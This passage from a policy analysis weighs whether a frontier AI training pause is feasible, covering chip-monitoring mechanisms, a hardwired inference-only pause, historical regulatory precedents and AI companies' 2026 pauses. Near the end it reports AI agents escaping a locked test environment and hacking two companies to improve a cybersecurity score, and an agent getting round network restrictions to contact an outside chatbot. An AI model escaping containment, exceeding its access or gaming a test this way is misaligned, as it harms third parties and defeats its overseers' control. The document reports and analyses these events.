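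Barnett recommends measures that would keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments would require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, pay for research on monitoring, and exchange information with rivals about large data centres. He also wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated. These controls may work against his other aims. Fithian told Nautilus that China has tried to build a complete supply chain of its own because the United States and its allies shut it out of parts of theirs. Export controls keep production concentrated for now, but they give China a reason to change that and probably don't make it more willing to admit American inspectors.

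### How ready the hardware is

Monitoring the chips, the third part of Barnett's regime, could involve many devices and procedures. Ansari reviewed research from 2022 to 2026, identified twenty mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, and rated how close each was to use. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Several mechanisms appear twice in the table because they have an easy version and a hard one.

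| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud companies' usage records; software that recognises training when the owner cooperates; rough power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on reports; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; software checks on a chip's location; licence checks using existing security features; recognising training when the owner resists; outside limits on cluster size; full control of chip production |
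| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Compute meters on the chip; tamper-resistant location hardware; secure reports on what a chip is running; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; a sealed second processor that records the chip's activity; licences enforced by the chip; off-switches; remote disabling |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; communication limits built into chips |

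Nine of the twenty mechanisms are deployable in at least one version. But of the six verification mechanisms, which let an outsider confirm an owner's claims, only physical inspection is deployable now. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Many of the available tools work best when the owner is not trying to hide anything. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Power monitoring can reveal that a large computing site exists but can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, which a state would want to know before deciding whether to accuse its rival of breaking a treaty.

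Location checks are closer to use. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses methods that the American government or outside auditors could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for export controls but think they could help to monitor an international agreement.

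A compute meter on the chip would be more useful to treaty inspectors because it would count operations directly. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. If the work began at the end of 2026, the meters would come into wide use between 2032 and 2034. On Wiens's account of feasibility, which counts only futures where the outcome arrives in time, a cap that relied on these meters would be infeasible for 2028 and perhaps feasible for 2035.

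The same problem affects the "Global Compute Pause Button", a proposal from Ramiah and colleagues that Ansari includes in the review. It would combine a registry of chips, chip licences that expire unless renewed, and a tamper-proof cap that halts a chip after a set number of operations. In one licensing scheme, which Ansari takes from a RAND report, a chip runs at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expires. Governments could pause training by declining to renew the licences. The registry is a near-term project, but the cap and the chip-level licences are at the research stage. Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

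Ansari thinks the technology for disabling chips remotely requires research, but rates the idea as politically speculative because many states would refuse to let someone else switch off their chips. More engineering could solve the technical problem, but the political objection depends on who controls the shutdown. One suggestion is to require approval from a majority of a group of governments, though nobody has designed that arrangement in detail.

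The ratings depend partly on how secure a mechanism has to be. Ansari thinks it would be enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering with governance hardware, even if a state could still tamper with it. International nuclear inspection works in roughly this way. This standard is easier to meet technically, but it only helps if other states respond to the evidence.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so "deployable" does not mean that anyone has used the mechanism in an arms agreement. Each rating also covers a single mechanism, but a cap needs several to work together. It is hard to infer from separate ratings whether mechanisms are feasible together, which Hamlin calls co-feasibility.

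### Limits on using models

A training compute threshold is less effective if models can become more capable after training. Many can, because they give better answers when they compute for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses much more compute during inference. The second model would be well below the threshold in the European AI Act, which ignores inference compute, as did the threshold in the revoked American order.

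This second review rates twenty mechanisms that would apply when people use a model. It rates fifteen as currently deployable, far more than in the hardware review, but the criteria differ slightly. Ansari describes the scale as identical, yet in the second review "currently deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying commercial technology, whether or not it is good enough for regulation. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years, and "requires R&D" means five to ten. Logging customers' requests for billing could therefore count as the basis for a monitoring mechanism, even if no regulator could rely on those logs.

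Ansari then considers who might try to defeat each mechanism: the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, or someone who retrains it. The mechanisms work if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capability. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and retraining can remove safeguards built into a model. The mechanisms are therefore more promising for domestic regulation than for a treaty between the United States and China, because under a treaty each side would need to check a state that runs its own models.

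A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater was one step more pessimistic about the other two, one of which was monitoring a model's written reasoning. A standard measure of agreement was 0.74, which is usually considered substantial, but a version that treats all disagreements as equally serious gave 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, neither number is very informative.

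### The hardwired pause

The Berkeley group's plan would avoid some of the immature mechanisms by changing what chips can do. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training requires. As production grew, owners would phase out their older chips. The group calls this a hardwired pause because the limit would be in the hardware, so inspectors would not have to watch what every new chip was doing.

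Some of what the plan needs already exists. Governments use export controls to restrict advanced chips and the machines that make them. Taalas, a Toronto company that AMD has agreed to buy, sells a chip with one model's weights permanently built in, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Analysts in the article doubted that many customers would want a chip tied to one model. Under a pause, such chips would go out of date more slowly, but customers would still need separate chips for each model.

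Taalas's first chip runs a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. If each parameter takes four bits, the chip stores about 4 gigabytes of weights, while the largest open models are around a terabyte, about 250 times as big. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article on the chip, acknowledges that the performance figures come from the company itself. The chip has memory for small adjustments to its model, so a rule that allowed only approved models would have to cover the adjustments too. It needs neither advanced packaging nor high-bandwidth memory, so governments could in principle restrict both to stop the production of training chips while factories went on making chips like this one.

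Other parts of the plan are still designs. Inference-only chips would have to run frontier models at the scale customers now expect. Until factories had made enough of them, governments would need to register most of the existing chips and check that their owners weren't using them for training. Fithian told Nautilus that much work had gone into tools for this, but that they were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid.

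He is more confident about finding the chips. They are expensive, so businesses record the purchases and report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. This argument is good for ordinary companies but weaker for smuggled chips, which Barnett notes may leave no formal records, and for chips in military data centres that states won't open to inspectors. Mint accepts that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

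IFP, a Washington think tank, found that earlier generations of AI chips stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. Developers retired them partly because better ones arrived. During a pause, no better training chips would arrive, so existing chips would remain the best available and could stay in use much longer, until they wore out or their owners gave them up. The plan therefore could not last ten years without its requirement to phase them out.

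A chip census would not have to find every chip. GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips to train, so inspectors could miss a few thousand without much danger. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Large violations would therefore be hard to hide at first, but it is less clear how long that would last. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, which announces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy limiting training may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it.

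Improvements in algorithms bring that point closer. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The next table starts with a five-month run on 100,000 chips and shows how many of the same chips would be enough to match its result in the same time.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
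|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.5 times | about 13,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 times | about 3,100 | about 100 |
| 3 times | about 400 | about 2 |

At the slowest rate Barnett cites, the chips needed for a frontier run of today's size would fit on a desk by the end of a ten-year pause. This exaggerates the problem in some ways. The figures are for matching an existing model, and going well beyond it would take more chips. Efficiency gains would probably also be smaller during a pause, because past gains came while developers had more computing power for experiments every year. And a couple of chips could not hold a frontier model in memory. But the table shows that the ten-year figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If it improved 1.5 times a year, inspectors would still be looking for well over a thousand chips at the end of the pause, compared with about a hundred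 if it doubled every year.

The authors acknowledge this dependence. Holliday gives the length as "maybe 10 years", and the commentary says a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training efficiency improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes another problem, that a growing stock of compute leaves less time to react to a violation. The plan does deal with this problem, because factories would stop adding training-capable chips. To deal with algorithms in the same way, it would need something like Barnett's research restrictions. The group suggests one concession to researchers, internationally governed "scientific preserves" where training-capable chips could run declared and transparent projects.

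The plan's largest assumption is still that both powers want a pause. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might get China interested, but he doesn't claim it could do so for ten years. Fithian thinks that if a superpower openly refused to pause, other countries could slow it by cutting off its supplies, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. The group's estimate, like the invented 0.35, is therefore for the two powers acting together, and is of little use for judging what either could achieve alone.

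The authors leave the decision to policymakers, and someone could accept their claim about feasibility and still think a pause is a bad idea. They acknowledge that a pause could turn existing developers into privileged monopolists, because nobody could train a competing model, and that governments would then have to regulate them.

### Inspectors instead of new chips

Human inspection, the oldest method on Ansari's list, can start without new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies. They could go almost anywhere in the buildings and read, but not alter, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. According to the article, inspectors could probably enforce detailed rules that counting chips can't, such as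 a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human involvement.

This would make verification quicker to start but more intrusive. A Chinese inspector who could read an American company's code might learn its training methods, which would narrow the lead the United States wants to protect. Inspectors would also see only the laboratories they knew about, so an agreement would still need a chip census or good intelligence work to give each side confidence that the other had no undeclared laboratory.

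Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the firm Gladstone AI, is more pessimistic about verification. He expects a serious AI accident to push President Trump into negotiating directly with President Xi. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today. He and AI Frontiers may both be right, because inspectors could check what a known laboratory is doing long before anyone could rule out a secret one. Whether that would be enough for an agreement depends on how large a secret project would have to be to matter and how much risk of one each government would accept.

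## How earlier claims of infeasibility turned out

Doubts like Harris's about verification are partly forecasts about technology. Companies and officials made similar forecasts about earlier limits, and we know how some of them turned out.

### Vinyl chloride

In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich told American health officials that three workers from one of its plants had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that struck no more than 20 to 30 people a year. All three had worked where the company made the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride gas. The industry's limit at the time was 500 parts of the gas per million parts of air (ppm). In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace safety rules, cut the limit to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. A study then found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm, and in October OSHA set a permanent limit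 of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

Manufacturers said they couldn't meet the proposed limit. In March a trade association had called any vinyl chloride limit below 50 ppm "all but impossible to meet" and warned of the "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such industry warnings. OSHA's own consultant was less alarmed but still doubted that engineering could get PVC plants below 10 to 15 ppm, and estimated that reaching the lowest detectable level would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound.

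OSHA conceded that every estimate of what plants could achieve was partly guesswork, because no manufacturer had yet tried all the available controls. It expected plants to reach 1 ppm eventually for most jobs, most of the time, and it required respirators where they didn't.

The manufacturers sued and lost in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). Clark, writing for a federal appeals court, told them to have "more faith in their own technological potentialities". He pointed out that they had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm limit and then made vast improvements within weeks. The court also held that OSHA could require technology that nobody had developed yet.

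The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) that the main industries complied fully within 18 months. They spent between $228 million and $278 million, although the most credible estimate beforehand had put the cost at about $1 billion. They mostly used methods discussed in advance, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation. Within a year, a new "stripping" process had also come onto the market, which improved PVC production and reduced exposure.

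The manufacturers were wrong, but that doesn't show that the court had good grounds for its confidence. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a legal commentary published at the time in Environmental Law Reporter, complained that the judges had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. The two sides were also answering slightly different questions, because the consultant had asked what engineering alone could achieve, while the court counted respirators as well.

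### What "feasible" means in workplace safety law

The 1970 statute behind these cases requires OSHA to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", so courts had to decide what "feasible" meant. Two rulings largely settled the question.

The first concerned OSHA's 1978 decision to cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the standard in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980). Under the court's test, a limit is technologically feasible if the typical firm in an industry could develop and install controls that meet it in most of its operations. It is economically feasible if the cost would not threaten the industry's existence or massively disrupt it.

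A limit can pass this test even if it would bankrupt some firms, because the test applies to the industry as a whole, which can survive the loss of its weakest firms. If every firm had to survive, the firm least able to pay for safety would in effect set the limit for all the others.

OSHA still had to produce evidence for each industry. Where it had not, the court suspended the requirement to meet the limit through engineering and work practices alone and gave the agency six months to reassess, as OSHA (1981) reported. Eleven years after that ruling, six industries were still contesting OSHA's findings before the D.C. Circuit (1991).

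The second ruling concerned OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. Textile manufacturers argued that OSHA had to show that the limit's benefits justified its costs. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *American Textile Manufacturers v. Donovan* (1981). It read "feasible" in its ordinary sense of "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the law. Like Southwood, the court separated whether something can be done from whether it is worth the cost.

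OSHA predicted that its cotton dust rule would cost textile manufacturers $280 million a year. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated the actual cost at about $83 million a year. The cost was lower mainly because foreign competition was already driving manufacturers to replace old machinery with machines that produced less dust.

A court can also uphold a finding of feasibility that later looks doubtful. The D.C. Circuit accepted that secondary smelters, which recover lead from old batteries, could meet the new lead limit. By 1994, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, most of them still exceeded even the old limit of 200. One technology that OSHA had counted on was in use at a single American smelter, which went bankrupt, and another was still "on the horizon". The smelters had invested no more than $20 million, compared with OSHA's estimate of $150 million in the same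 dollars. They relied instead on respirators and better hygiene, and their workers' blood lead levels fell.

Analysts disagree about what went wrong. OSHA enforced the engineering requirement weakly, which suggests the smelters could have done more. But the price of lead collapsed after 1979, and many more smelters would probably have closed if they had spent what OSHA expected. The limit may have been feasible in 1978 and much less so by 1985.

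The legal test only partly applies to AI. If a compute cap bankrupted one frontier developer but the others adapted, the cap would count as feasible under it. A moratorium is harder to classify, because the courts were considering industries that would keep making the same product more safely, while a moratorium stops developers from making new models.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is closer to a moratorium, because governments ended production of the chemicals themselves. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam packaging and electronics. In the 1970s scientists warned that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet rays.

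DuPont, the largest producer, argued for delay. In a 1986 statement, it explained that it had expected any damage to be gradual, so it had thought there was time to wait for better science before regulating further. DuPont was mainly claiming that limits were premature rather than impossible.

In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a report linked CFCs to a 2.3% thinning of the ozone layer since 1969. Within days, DuPont's chairman told senators that the company would stop making CFCs altogether, though he gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

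DuPont continued to warn against phasing out CFCs too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials said alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project). Developed countries ended nearly all CFC production by the start of 1996. By then most new American cars had air conditioning that used HFC-134a, which nobody could produce commercially in 1986.

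People still disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. Maxwell and a co-author (1997) argue that the company's economic interests helped shape the international rules, as did public alarm about the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. DuPont owned patents on several promising substitutes, so a ban on the old chemicals could have increased its market share. If this is right, the obstacle in the early 1980s was largely motivational and disappeared when the company's interests changed.

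The years of delay may also have made the phase-out cheaper, because chemists used the time to look for substitutes. An immediate ban in 1980 might have cost nearly as much as its opponents said. A company that says a limit would be very expensive can therefore be right about the cost today but overestimate the cost in ten years.

### Predicted and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 regulations, most of them American rules on the environment or workplace safety. Predicted total costs were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

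This is weaker evidence against industry warnings than it seems, because the predictions came from regulators. The economists left out industry's own estimates, which they thought companies might deliberately inflate. The result also depends on how cost is measured. For federal environmental and workplace rules, regulators underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

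The two results differ because regulators often overestimated how much a rule would achieve. If an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on a filter and only 50 comply, the total cost is half the prediction, even though the agency was right about the price of a filter. Spending on a 1976 rule for coke ovens was low for this reason. In a 1999 working version of the study, Harrington and colleagues point out that in such cases society gets less as well as paying less.

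Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, did better than other rules. Under them, each unit of pollution consistently cost less to remove than regulators had predicted, and unexpected inventions were an important reason.

Later reviews weakly support the same conclusion. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2017) made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. In *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023) found only 28 peer-reviewed studies of actual costs, covering 13 environmental rules.

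Harrington and colleagues note that officials, by contrast, tend to underestimate the cost of railways, weapons and other public works, and that overruns are especially large for first-of-a-kind projects. Under a compute cap, the burden on developers might turn out smaller than they say, as it did for PVC manufacturers. But monitored data centres and inference-only chips would be first-of-a-kind projects, so supporters of a cap may be underestimating what those would cost.

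### Two arms-control treaties

Critics of an AI treaty often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon points out that the world had five recognised nuclear states when the treaty was ratified and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since.

This count looks better when compared with forecasts from the 1960s. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Three of the four newcomers (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined the treaty, and historians generally think Israel had a weapon before the treaty took effect. The fourth, North Korea, joined and later withdrew.

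Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to prevent, though, and may have exaggerated it. Even if he didn't, something other than the treaty may have prevented it. The Free Beacon argues that most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a treaty alone, but it also suggests that states will give up a powerful weapon if they get enough in return.

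The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is a better example for the critics. It banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

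The convention's lack of inspections helps to explain why it was easy both to agree to and to break. A forecast that states would never sign such a treaty would have been wrong, though not all of the states that signed it kept to it.

### How closely these cases resemble AI

| Case | Substitute | Producers | Visibility | Military value | Effect of technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | Cleaner ways to make the same plastic | 21 companies making PVC | High, in known factories | Little | Made the limit cheaper |
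| CFCs | New chemicals within a few years | A few large firms | High | Little | Made the limit cheaper |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection by an ally, for some states | A few states | Fairly high, because fuel plants are large | Very high | Slowly made weapons easier to build |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Any state with suitable laboratories | Low | Disputed | Made weapons easier to build |
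| Frontier AI training | Existing models, for current uses | Few developers and few chipmakers | High for large runs, low for research on algorithms | Potentially very high | Makes a compute cap easier to evade |

The chemical cases are the better guide to what developers might say about costs, because they involved a few companies that knew more than the regulator and had a reason to sound pessimistic. A requirement to train models more safely resembles the vinyl chloride rule, because companies could keep selling their product under either. A moratorium resembles the CFC phase-out, but customers would have a less complete substitute. They could keep using existing models, but no other product would give them what a more capable model might.

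The chemical cases are much weaker evidence of whether the United States and China would keep an agreement, since no government expected to gain a military advantage by secretly making CFCs. The nuclear and biological weapons treaties are more relevant, and which is the better comparison depends on how many chips training requires. As long as a frontier run takes 100,000 chips, training resembles nuclear fuel production, which needs scarce equipment and large buildings. If better algorithms reduced that to a few hundred chips, training would be more like biological weapons research, which a state can hide inside an ordinary laboratory.

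Technical change would therefore work against a compute cap, whereas it helped the regulators of vinyl chloride and CFCs by making compliance cheaper. Waiting for costs to fall worked reasonably well for CFCs but could be a serious mistake for AI.

In 1984 OSHA limited hospital workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, to 1 ppm. Some experts wanted a limit of about 0.1 ppm, but OSHA found that nobody could reliably measure such a low level. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was correct at the time, but concern about the gas soon led to better instruments that largely solved the problem. Demand for ways to monitor AI chips might also lead to better tools, although hospitals were not trying to evade measurement, as some chip owners might.

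The other rule, from 1988, allowed factories to start power presses with an electronic sensor if an independent body certified the safety system. OSHA had judged this feasible, and the technology already worked in Europe. Seven years later no certifier had come forward, apparently because insurers and similar organisations feared lawsuits and saw little profit in certification. A law that relied on outside auditors for AI models could fail the same way.

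### Which cases people remember

A researcher who collects only warnings that proved false will conclude that industries always exaggerate, and one who collects only broken treaties will conclude that agreements never hold. Even a researcher who tries to be fair can study the outcome of a limit only if somebody adopted it.

Suppose companies call 100 proposed rules infeasible, and regulators adopt 30 of them and drop the rest. The numbers are invented.

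| | Companies were right | Companies were wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Dropped | 60 | 10 | 70 |

A researcher who studies only the adopted rules will find that the companies were wrong in 25 of 30 cases (83%), but across all the proposals they were wrong in 35%. Studying only adopted rules could also understate how often companies were wrong. If regulators had believed too many false warnings, the dropped rules might include dozens that companies could easily have met, and nobody would have found out.

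Grain dust can explode, so OSHA considered making grain elevators clean it up once it was a sixty-fourth of an inch deep. It decided that this was infeasible and chose an eighth of an inch in 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the industry coped with the weaker rule, but that this experience could not show whether the stricter one would have worked.

The cost studies have the same problem. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts, some of whom were sure that detailed evidence existed about particular rules, but the team often found nothing it could use. Eight of the 25 rules in their working version used market incentives, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. The team suggests that these rules were easier to study and that economists took a special interest in them.

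Kopits and Wolverton, in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they plan how to measure its results. Researchers would then no longer be limited to studying the rules that happen to have left good data. This would not help with proposals that regulators dropped, which so far include most proposals to cap or halt AI training.

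## How developers, governments and the public have responded to calls for restraint

No government has yet halted frontier AI training, so there is no past halt to evaluate. But people have been calling for one since 2023, and the responses are evidence of what developers and governments can and will do. A company that stops a training run shows that it can, but when a company keeps training, outsiders often can't tell whether it is unable to stop, unwilling to, or unconvinced that stopping would help.

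### The 2023 letter and SB 1047

More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Nautilus. Felstead said the labs refused because they distrusted one another, but Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. In his view, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

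If other developers agreed with him, their refusal to pause in 2023 is weak evidence about what they would do today. But the explanation is convenient for him, since he heads a company that didn't pause, and he gave it three years later.

California's SB 1047 was a milder proposal, but it would have had legal force. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that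 a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI's warning that people would leave was a forecast about its own industry, and because of the veto it was never tested. Newsom objected to the bill's design, and his objection would have applied even if every developer had been happy to comply.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post in his AI newsletter, that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its existing safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

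### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made its own promise to stop under certain conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

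Anthropic dropped this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. The old policy set out which safeguards each level of capability would require. The new one contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

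Anthropic's stated reason, given in the policy, is that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Mentat's anonymous web page *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the source of this quotation, objects that any future pause now depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own leaders. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. When it announced version 3.0, the company also presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

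The main reason for the revision is that competitors would continue if Anthropic paused, which is a much weaker argument against a halt that binds them too. None of the reasons is that Anthropic was unable to pause. But the revision does show how little a voluntary promise constrains the company that made it. Anthropic could withdraw the commitment without anyone's permission, so a competitor or government that had relied on it in 2025 could no longer do so in 2026.

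People disagree about how firm the promise had been. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that readers could easily get the impression that the policy bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and said Anthropic was responsible for this. Another replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it did bind the company. If the old policy was never a firm promise, dropping it is weaker evidence that AI companies go back on their word, but better evidence that outsiders can't tell which promises are firm.

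### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

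OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for good results, and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described a similar pause in its riskier training environments. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader halt in September after an agent in a training run got round network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked that halt to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

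Anthropic's longest pause began in November. Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next frontier model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describe the terms.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
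|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | Two weeks | The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, then restarted |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments | The company's other training |
| OpenAI, September | "All other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | Work on less capable models |
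| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale internal research |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at flagging misuse | Existing models stayed on sale |

These pauses refute one version of the infeasibility claim, that competition leaves a developer no choice but to carry on. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing on the Nasdaq in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, so it was willing to tell new investors that its next product would be late. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security progress did not satisfy him by January. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

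Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 6% of the six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

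Lifland expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one. He estimates that if the company kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. Lifland gives all these figures as medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from a model of a process nobody has observed yet.

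A general moratorium would require much more of developers than any of these pauses did. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to start again, so neither had to trust a competitor or convince one that it had really stopped. Both also paused to fix problems they had an interest in fixing. Under a moratorium, they would have to stop even when they thought their own work was safe. A developer with a lead of a few months can lose two weeks, or perhaps six, and stay ahead, but a halt of several years would use up any lead unless everyone else halted too.

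One company's restraint did not lead the others to stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes paused at around the same time, but after incidents of their own rather than under an agreement. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer can halt a particular kind of work alone for weeks, but almost no evidence about whether four or five developers, some in another country, would all stay halted for years.

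### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

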